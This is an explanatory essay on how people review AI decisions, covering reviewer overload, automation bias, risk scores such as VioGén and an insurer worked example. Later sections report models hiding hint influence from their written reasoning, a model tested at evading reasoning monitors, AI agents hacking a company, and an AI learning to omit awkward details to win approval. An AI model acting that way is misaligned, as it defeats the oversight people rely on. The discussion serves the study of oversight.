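Most software companies have a colleague check each proposed code change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of merged changes per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes at that company from January 2024 to April 2026.

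The company came close to its target after ten months. By then, it was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

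He and colleagues also found that the share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many without comment as before. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the change carefully and found no fault. But reviewers probably read each change less carefully than before, because they had more to review and the changes were larger.

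The company's merged code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such short-term measures miss outages, code that is hard to maintain, and defects nobody has found yet. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people no longer did, or the human reviews the company gave up may never have caught much. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may see smaller changes.

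Evidence from open-source software, where reviews are public, is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and this share held steady. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, which the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person together with an AI closed without any explicit review. These changes got less scrutiny when they came from people who did not own the code than when they came from core members,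 while the opposite was true of changes that people wrote alone.

If the example insurer's escalated claims and reviewing staff grew by the same factors as at He and colleagues' company, it would have 900 hours to review 15,500 claims. The time per claim would fall from 7.2 minutes to about 3.5.

### Fatigue and approval habits

Each of the insurer's reviewers reads about 50 claims in a six-hour day, and may not check equally well throughout. Julie Bedard of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and her co-authors surveyed 1,488 full-time American employees for a Harvard Business Review article, which BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) summarizes. Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). Respondents said they were more productive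 with up to three AI tools, but much less productive with four or more.

Bedard and her co-authors use "brain fry" for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reported that 14% of AI users said they had experienced it. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, in which co-author Gabriella Rosen Kellerman discussed the errors that come with it, puts the increase in major errors at 39%. Managers may underestimate the problem because they suffer from it less. ITPro reported that about 9% of people in management and leadership had brain fry, compared with 18% in software development.

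These figures are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. The question about brain fry mentioned the supposed cause, so anyone who was tired and used AI a lot could easily say yes. People who oversee several AI tools may also have already had more demanding jobs. The survey didn't measure how many of an AI's errors a tired person overlooks, which an employer of reviewers would most need to know.

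Supervision also changes as people get used to an AI. The AI company Anthropic published data on users of its programming agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users approve each of the agent's actions by default but can switch to automatic approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

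The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for less experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but by monitoring its work and stepping in when needed instead of approving each step. This would be a sensible use of limited attention, and some of the interruptions do look like supervision, since in 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. But in another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without checking its work. People also have more occasion to interrupt an agent that no longer stops for permission. Anthropic did not measure how many errors either group missed, and it has a commercial interest in customers trusting its agent to work alone.

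People were also less involved in more complex tasks. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, a person had some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. One reason Anthropic gives is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Three ways to give reviewers more time

A minimum review time would rule out the batch signing that ProPublica described. Suppose the insurer requires 15 minutes per claim. Reviewing all 5,000 would take 1,250 hours, so the insurer would need more than ten reviewers instead of five, and the monthly cost would rise from $60,000 to $125,000. If a wrong decision costs $2,000, the insurer would recover the extra $65,000 once the reviewers prevented 33 more errors, which means correcting a little over 63% of the errors instead of 60%.

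Longer reviews are therefore well worth it if they help even slightly, but requiring them may not help. The insurer can make a reviewer keep a file open for 15 minutes, but can't make the reviewer think about it. In visual search, slower responses did not improve detection, and if Dewis and colleagues are right about mind wandering, reviewers may spend the extra minutes thinking about something else. Assessing a claim takes more reasoning than searching a picture, so extra time could help more with claims. The insurer could test this by requiring 15-minute reviews for a random group of claims and comparing the results with those of ordinary reviews.

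A cap on cases per reviewer is meant to reduce fatigue and pressure from managers. Cigna did the opposite by sending its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. If the insurer capped each reviewer at 30 claims a day, or 12 minutes per claim, its five reviewers would get through 3,000 a month. The insurer could hire four more people to handle the other 2,000. If it held those claims back instead, its backlog would grow by 2,000 every month.

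It could also let the AI's decisions on those 2,000 claims take effect without review, but the reviewers would then have to correct a larger share of the errors in the rest. If the 1,000 errors were spread evenly over the queue, 600 would be in the 3,000 claims that people still reviewed, and the reviewers would have to correct about 87% of them to remove as many errors as they do now. If the AI's uncertainty estimates were good enough to put 800 of the errors among those claims, they would have to correct only about 64%. A cap without more staff is therefore a reasonable choice only for an organization that can rank its doubtful cases well.

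The last option is to slow the AI down to the pace of review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes with a commented review grew only about 1.7-fold. If managers had kept the share of such changes at 39%, total output could have grown only by about that much, instead of 3.1-fold, unless reviewers had found time for more. Slowing down would do far more harm at the insurer. With five reviewers and 15 minutes per claim, people could review 2,400 escalated claims a month, so the AI could decide only 48,000 claims. The customers who filed the other 52,000 would have to wait, although the AI would have decided about 98% of those claims correctly. Slowing down makes more sense where a delay does little harm and a mistake is hard to undo.

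He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The company they studied measured its success by the number of merged changes, which did not reflect that the share no person had reviewed had risen from 11% to 32%.

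## Why reviewers tend to accept the AI's answer

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a wrong decision, because she usually sees the AI's proposal before forming her own view. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it since the 1990s, at first mostly in aircraft cockpits. It means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert, even when other evidence shows that the machine is wrong.

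### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias takes two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, the insurer's AI might recommend refusing a claim because the damage looks like damp, and the reviewer might approve the refusal even though the plumber's report in the file describes a burst pipe. An omission error is missing something because the AI did not flag it. If the AI marks the total on an invoice as doubtful, the reviewer may check the sum and never notice that the invoice is for a different address.

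In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simulated flight. Some had only instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The students knew that the computer was usually right and the instruments were always right. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, while students with only instruments missed the same events about 3% of the time. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

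Experts also tend to accept an AI's wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the share fell from about 80% to about 20%.

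### Why approving is safer for the reviewer

A reviewer may also approve a decision she believes is wrong, because she alone would be blamed for a mistaken override. If she approves an AI's mistake, part of the blame falls on the system, the managers who bought it and every colleague who approved similar cases.

Let q be the chance, in her judgement, that the AI is wrong. Suppose a mistaken approval brings her an amount of blame A, and a mistaken override an amount B. If she only wants to avoid blame, she will override when

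q·A > (1−q)·B

which is the same as q > B/(A + B). If both mistakes bring equal blame, she overrides whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame, she overrides only above 80%, and approves a refusal that she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. She may have read the file with great care. Training her to pay attention would not help, but her manager could help by treating the two mistakes alike.

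Some evidence suggests that outsiders do assign blame this way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for following the advice than for rejecting it.

### Experiments with a biased AI

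The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, and in a separate game they decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not.

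Next, 1,411 bankers and human resources staff each chose between two applicants 12 times, either with or without an AI's grades. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers warned those who used a generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who chose alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, it turned into a preference for men. The warning did not make people less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. But they followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always taking the AI's advice. However, the researchers did not test their models on separate applicants,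 so the AI may look better than it was.

The Joint Research Centre has described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while the Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. Both are accurate. A weak influence that pushes every decision in the same direction can change who gets the job, even if reviewers often disagree with the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed an aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair AI to suit their own prejudices. Their data support the second conclusion less well, since participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much without an AI as with one.

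An experiment at the University of Washington found much more deference. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and memberships signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI's advice to control how biased it was. The best-known result, in the title of TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, was the upper end of what they found. Participants had little reason to disagree with the AI, because the qualified candidates were equally good on paper. The Joint Research Centre's professionals, by contrast, saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview scores, and they had money at stake. The Washington experiment shows that people will adopt an AI's preference when they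 have none of their own, but not that they will follow it against the evidence.

### When people trust the machine too little

Other studies find no special deference to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from the algorithm.

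In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were on their guard after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate families who received childcare benefits. If so, their caution may fade as people forget the scandal. The experiments compare an algorithm with a human expert, so they do not rule out that people defer too much to both.

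People can also reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading.

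A human and an AI can do worse together than one of them would alone if the human trusts the AI too much or too little. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Adding the AI usually improved the result when people alone were better, but adding people usually made it worse when the AI alone was better.

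Most of these experiments used systems much weaker than today's, but later studies with language models have found similar losses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4's help and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4's help had access to better answers but made little use of them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the advice for half of the cases. Doctors who received this advice scored about 73%, against 85% for those who received correct advice throughout. Both groups had taken a course on using AI.

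These results fit together if people often cannot tell when the AI is right. They then follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, and how often they agree with the AI overall depends on the task, the warnings they have heard and the consequences they would face for a mistake. This is a problem for the insurer, whose reviewers are useful only if they can tell the AI's wrong decisions from its right ones.

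### VioGén, the Spanish police's risk score

Spain has used the VioGén system since 2007 to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, which had 35 risk indicators in the 2019 version, and the system calculates a risk level. The level determines what protection the woman receives, from follow-up calls to 24-hour police protection.

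*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organization Eticas, reports that officers kept the risk level the system calculated in 95% of cases. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona because the interior ministry never gave it the data to measure the rate itself. The 95% therefore describes a much older version of the system.

Eticas concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and let the system replace their own judgement. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* mentions critics who say that some officers "blindly rely" on it. Police were initially sceptical of the algorithm, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Excessive trust could cost lives, and BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk.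 Then she was killed* describes one woman who died after VioGén had underestimated the danger she was in.

Officers also have practical reasons not to raise a level. Every increase means requesting patrols or guard duty that colleagues must carry out, and the BBC reports that the unit in Malaga already deals with about ten reports a day.

But the rules also push the agreement rate up. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a level is too high counts as agreeing with it. The interior ministry's current protocol (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025) keeps this rule and allows an increase when officers see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover. Officers also answer the questions themselves, so the level already reflects their view of the case, and they have less reason to change it than someone who had not answered the questions.

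Many of the risk levels are probably right as well. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, found that no further assault followed in the great majority of low-risk cases. The system did less well at the high levels, which officers cannot lower. Many women at those levels also suffered no further assault, although police protection may be part of the reason. Homicides are so rare that any system or officer will miss some unless they treat a very large number of women as being in mortal danger.

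### What an agreement rate can show

An agreement rate means little unless one also knows how often the machine is wrong. If e is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, and d and f again stand for the shares of errors corrected and right decisions spoiled, then

override rate = e·d + (1−e)·f

Suppose the insurer's reviewers agreed with the AI on 95% of the 5,000 escalated claims, the same rate at which Spanish police agreed with VioGén. They would override the other 250. The queue contains 1,000 errors, so even if every override was correct, they would let 750 errors through. That would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. But if the queue contained only 250 errors, perfect reviewers would also agree 95% of the time. If it contained only 50, at least 200 of the 250 overrides would be mistakes, and the insurer should worry that its reviewers disagree too much.

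Nobody knows e for VioGén. Police protect the women whom the system rates as high risk, so the absence of an assault does not prove that the rating was wrong. We therefore cannot tell from the 95% whether officers are careful.

A better test compares how often reviewers override right and wrong decisions. Someone who approves everything, or overrides at random, has the same override rate for both. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) makes this comparison using real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. The hotline used an algorithm to score reports of abuse or neglect, and a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. The staff who screened the calls followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They had their own information from the call and from official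 records, which the insurer's reviewers will often lack.

### Remedies for deference

One remedy is for reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related methods, making people wait for the AI's answer and making them ask for it. The 199 participants were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals. With the three methods taken together, they followed wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. However, participants liked these methods less, and the methods mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

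Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's can also make them reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They did not take longer, although a common objection to the method is that it slows reviewers down.

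Whether deciding first helps the insurer depends on the size of each effect. Suppose it raised the share of errors that reviewers correct from 60% to 70%, but also raised the share of right decisions they spoil from 5% to 7%. They would correct 700 errors and create 280, for a net gain of 420 instead of 400. If the share of right decisions they spoil rose to 8% instead, the net gain would fall to 380, and the change would be harmful.

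What happens after the reviewer and the AI have both answered may matter more than the order in which they answer. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors a system that compared their diagnosis with the AI's and set out where they disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors with ordinary reference materials scored 75%. The order may have made little difference because a reviewer who has to resolve a stated disagreement cannot simply click "approve".

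Planting known errors can make reviewers more suspicious, and it also measures how many errors they catch. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Some saw the adviser fail during training, while others only heard that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was too small to show whether they would also follow wrong advice less often.

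If the insurer planted ten such claims a month in each reviewer's queue, checking them would take about 1% of the reviewer's time. After a year it would have 120 results per reviewer, enough to estimate the share of errors each one catches to within about nine percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Otherwise, reviewers may learn to spot the tests without getting better at their job. They may also start to see errors that are not there, as happens in visual search.

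Many organizations ask reviewers to explain an override but not an approval, which makes disagreeing more work. Requiring a short reason for both would make the effort more equal, but reviewers might paste the same stock phrase into every approval, and there is little direct evidence on how well the requirement works. A 2011 Kentucky law told judges to consult a risk score when setting bail, and to explain themselves only if they departed from the recommendation for defendants at low or moderate risk. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that bail decisions changed significantly at first, but that judges drifted back to their old habits over time. Having to give a reason evidently did not stop experienced judges from disagreeing. It may deter claims reviewers more, because they have less standing and a manager watching their output.

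*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides the best-known evidence for holding reviewers to account, from a similar flight simulation. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions in an interview afterwards made fewer errors of both kinds than students who did not have to justify anything. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not have this benefit. The students had to defend what they had accepted as well as what they had rejected, so the study is also the closest thing to a test of requiring reasons for both. Cigna's monthly count of the cases each doctor cleared held its reviewers to account for volume instead of accuracy.

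The effect may not carry over to experienced staff. In *Automation bias: Decision making and performance in high-tech cockpits* (1998), Mosier and colleagues tested something similar on professional pilots, and telling them they were accountable made no measurable difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals already expect to answer for their work, so telling them again adds little. An employer also has to know the right decision before it can judge anyone's accuracy, and for ordinary claims this takes an audit.

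Two other remedies have helped less than one might hope. Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias and errors: are crews better than individuals?* (2000) found that telling people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that pairs of students were as likely as single students to make either kind. Having a second person sign off is therefore a poor substitute for two independent judgements, in which neither reviewer knows what the other or the AI has decided.

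### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when reviewers do their best. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the machine, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

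Green argues that these rules all rely on people to recognize the machine's errors, which the experiments show they cannot do reliably. The rules also create a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt an algorithm that is too inaccurate or unfair to decide alone, point to the official who signs each decision, and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the people who bought or built the system.

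He would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

Oversight may fail because organizations set it up badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person can oversee an AI effectively only if she can intervene, knows enough to recognize a problem, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for example) and wants to do the job properly. An employer can influence all four conditions. In the paper's workshops, people had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for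 mistakes the AI was likely to make or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure whether these approaches catch more errors.

This reply contradicts Green less than it seems to, because he argues only that an agency should have to prove that its oversight works, not that oversight can never work. The evidence from the Pennsylvania hotline supports both sides. Its staff did recognize many wrong scores, but researchers could show this only because they had detailed records of what the staff saw and decided. The EU Policy Lab reached a conclusion close to Green's from its own experiment, and called for organizations to monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions rather than rely on individual overseers.

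Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make a different objection in *Humans in the Loop*, pointing out that people in such a process serve purposes besides correcting errors. A person may be there to give reasons, to slow the process down, or to treat those affected with respect. Natalia Morlas, who leads a Spanish victims' group, made the last point about VioGén when she said that a victim "has to be treated by people, not by machines" (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). An officer who listens to a frightened woman does something valuable even if he never changes a score. But this argument applies only to reviewers who meet the people affected. The insurer's customers never speak to the reviewer who approves a refusal, and may not know she exists.

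Green's proposal has a weakness similar to that of the rules he criticizes. The officials who assess an agency's plan would also receive a finished proposal from people who know more about it than they do, and could approve it out of habit. But they would assess one system at a time rather than 50 claims a day, and they could ask for evidence that no individual reviewer could collect. In the insurer's case, that evidence would be a trial on old claims with known right answers, which would have to show that its reviewers correct more errors than they create.

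## When the reviewer cannot see how the decision was reached

A reviewer who does well in a trial on old claims can still approve a wrong decision because she cannot see how the AI reached it. She may have only the AI's summary, the AI's stated reasons may not be the real ones, the case may be beyond her expertise, or the harm may lie in a pattern that no single file shows. Fixing one of these problems often does not fix the others.

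### Four claims the reviewer cannot judge

To save time, the insurer might show its reviewers an AI-written summary instead of the whole file. In one burst-pipe claim, the plumber reports that the pipe split overnight and mentions some older damp on a nearby wall. The summary mentions only the damp, so the refusal looks clearly right. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported output into a polished document that no longer shows any doubt. The reviewer would have noticed the mistake within a minute or two of opening the plumber's report, but the summary gives her no reason to open it.

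In a claim for a stolen bicycle, the AI proposes refusing payment and gives the missing receipt as its reason. The reviewer sees that the receipt is missing and approves the refusal. But the AI has paid many similar claims without a receipt. It proposed refusing this one because of an old note in which an employee had called the customer's previous claim suspicious. The reviewer has confirmed only that the receipt is missing, which had little to do with the result.

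A homeowner claims $40,000 for cracks in a wall, and the dispute is about whether the ground began to move before the policy started. The file contains an engineer's full report, and the AI's account of its reasoning is accurate. The reviewer still cannot tell whether the AI has interpreted the soil measurements correctly, because she is not an engineer. Such cases may become more common if reviewers lose skills because they rarely decide claims themselves.

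Suppose an AI refuses a claim for a storm-damaged roof because the photographs are undated and the policy requires proof of when the damage happened. Any reviewer could defend this refusal. But older customers more often send printed photographs, which are undated, and the AI refuses their storm claims twice as often as other customers'. If 400 older customers claim for storm damage each month and a reviewer sees 1% of all claims, she will see about four of theirs, which is too few for her to notice the doubled refusal rate.

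Some patterns cannot be seen from within a single company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of these were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so the difference is not all error. But a manager who signs one of an applicant's 20 rejections cannot know about the other 19.

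### Formal and real authority

The insurer's reviewers may override any proposal they see, yet in all four claims the AI in effect decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997) describe this situation among people in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Whether a superior has real authority as well as formal authority depends on what she knows.

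In their model, a principal (the superior) and an agent (her subordinate) can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects all look alike at first, and some would do serious harm, so neither person wants to pick one blindly. By making an effort, the principal has a probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has a probability e. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth α·B to the principal on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1. The closer their interests, the higher α is.

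If the principal is informed, she chooses her own favourite and gets B. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because α·B is better than nothing and any other project might be a harmful one. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she can expect

E·B + (1−E)·e·α·B

The second part covers the cases in which the principal has the right to decide but the agent actually makes the decision. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is the best an uninformed principal can do.

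Now suppose she gives the agent the right to decide. He chooses his favourite whenever he is informed, and follows her suggestion when only she is. She can then expect

e·α·B + (1−e)·E·B

If both of them make the same effort as before, subtracting the second expression from the first gives the value to her of keeping the right to decide:

E·e·(1−α)·B

This is zero when E is zero, so a reviewer who learns nothing except what the AI tells her gains nothing from her power to override it.

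The insurer's AI always has a proposal, so e is 1. In the model, an informed agent makes no mistakes and differs from the principal only in preferences, but α can also stand for the chance that the AI's proposal is right, which is 80% in the reviewers' queue. If a right decision is worth $2,000 more than a wrong one, a reviewer who approves everything secures an average of $1,600 of that per claim, and finding the right answer herself would add $400. If the AI improved until 95% of the queue was right, finding the answer would add only $100. Aghion and Tirole's principal likewise supervises less when she can trust her agent more. Unlike automation bias, this deference involves no error of judgement. A perfectly rational reviewer would check less as the AI got better, and would let through most of the remaining errors.

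Other parts of Aghion and Tirole's model fit an AI less well. In the model, close supervision discourages the agent from gathering information, since the principal may overrule him, but the prospect of being overridden is unlikely to make an AI read a file less carefully. The model also predicts that an agent whose interests differ from the principal's may withhold information that would help her overrule him. An AI could learn to do something similar if its developers trained it on whether reviewers approve its proposals, because a summary that leaves out awkward details is more likely to be approved.

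A footnote in the paper describes one way the uninformed principal can use her authority when the agent has hard information, which she can verify, rather than soft information, which she has to take on trust. If one of the options would leave her worse off than doing nothing, she can withhold approval until the agent proves that he is not proposing it. This rules out the worst project, though she still does not know which is best. Likewise, the insurer's reviewer could sign a refusal only if the AI attaches the policy exclusion and the document that shows it applies. She would then have some real authority, as long as she can understand the attachments.

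### Does a model's written reasoning show why it answered as it did?

Many language models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If these steps reliably showed what produced the answer, the reviewer of the bicycle claim could read them and find the old note.

Researchers test this by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints such as a professor's opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in about 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Young cites an earlier study that found a rate of only 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Young's study, models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with a previous answer, at 35.5%. These hints resemble the bicycle claim, where an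 earlier judgement about the customer shaped the new one. The percentages depend partly on how researchers count an acknowledgement, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 13 points apart.

A reviewer who sees only the final answer misses more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint and searched their reasoning and answers for words related to it. In 55% of the cases such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 12% they appeared in neither. They almost never appeared only in the answer. This does not prove that models conceal their reasons, because words such as "source" or "pattern" can turn up by chance in a long text, and a short answer has to leave out most of the reasoning. Still, the result suggests that the insurer should give reviewers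 the AI's reasoning as well as its conclusion, if the supplier makes it available.

Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, conclude from earlier studies that a model's written reasoning often differs from the hidden computations behind its answer. They advise against treating written reasoning as a sufficient explanation without further checks, but would keep using it for communication and monitoring. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are useful by a more practical standard, which counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. Both conclusions can be true, because an explanation may improve predictions on average and still leave out whatever decided the particular claim a reviewer has to sign.

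Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company also found that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions. It nevertheless concluded that developers need ways of auditing models that do not rely on reading their reasoning.

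Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported similar difficulties with their newest models. Google DeepMind added that its model's reasoning was still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman list five things outsiders would need to know, including whether the reasoning is readable, whether it is faithful, and how much it adds to watching the model's actions alone. None of the three companies discloses all five, and their disclosures rest mostly on their own private tests.

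Reading a model's reasoning can still be valuable. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its system for monitoring their reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying its reported design and going further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI has not fully confirmed that design.

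The insurer's review procedure can therefore stop working when the model's supplier upgrades it. Reviewers would see the same kind of text on the same screen, but the text might contain less of what they need. The insurer would have to repeat its tests after every upgrade.

### Explanations and original documents

Kasneci and Kasneci cite several studies in which explanations did not reliably help people judge how far to rely on an AI. An explanation from the AI comes from the same system that made the decision, and fluent text can be convincing even when it is wrong.

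A reviewer can learn more by testing an explanation than by reading it. In the bicycle claim, she could add a receipt to a copy of the file and run the AI again. If it still refuses, the missing receipt was not the whole reason. If it pays after she removes the old note, the note mattered. Each test takes seconds and does not rely on the AI's account of itself. But she has to think of removing the note, so the insurer could instead run such tests automatically for facts that should never affect a claim, repeating each one several times because the AI's answers can vary.

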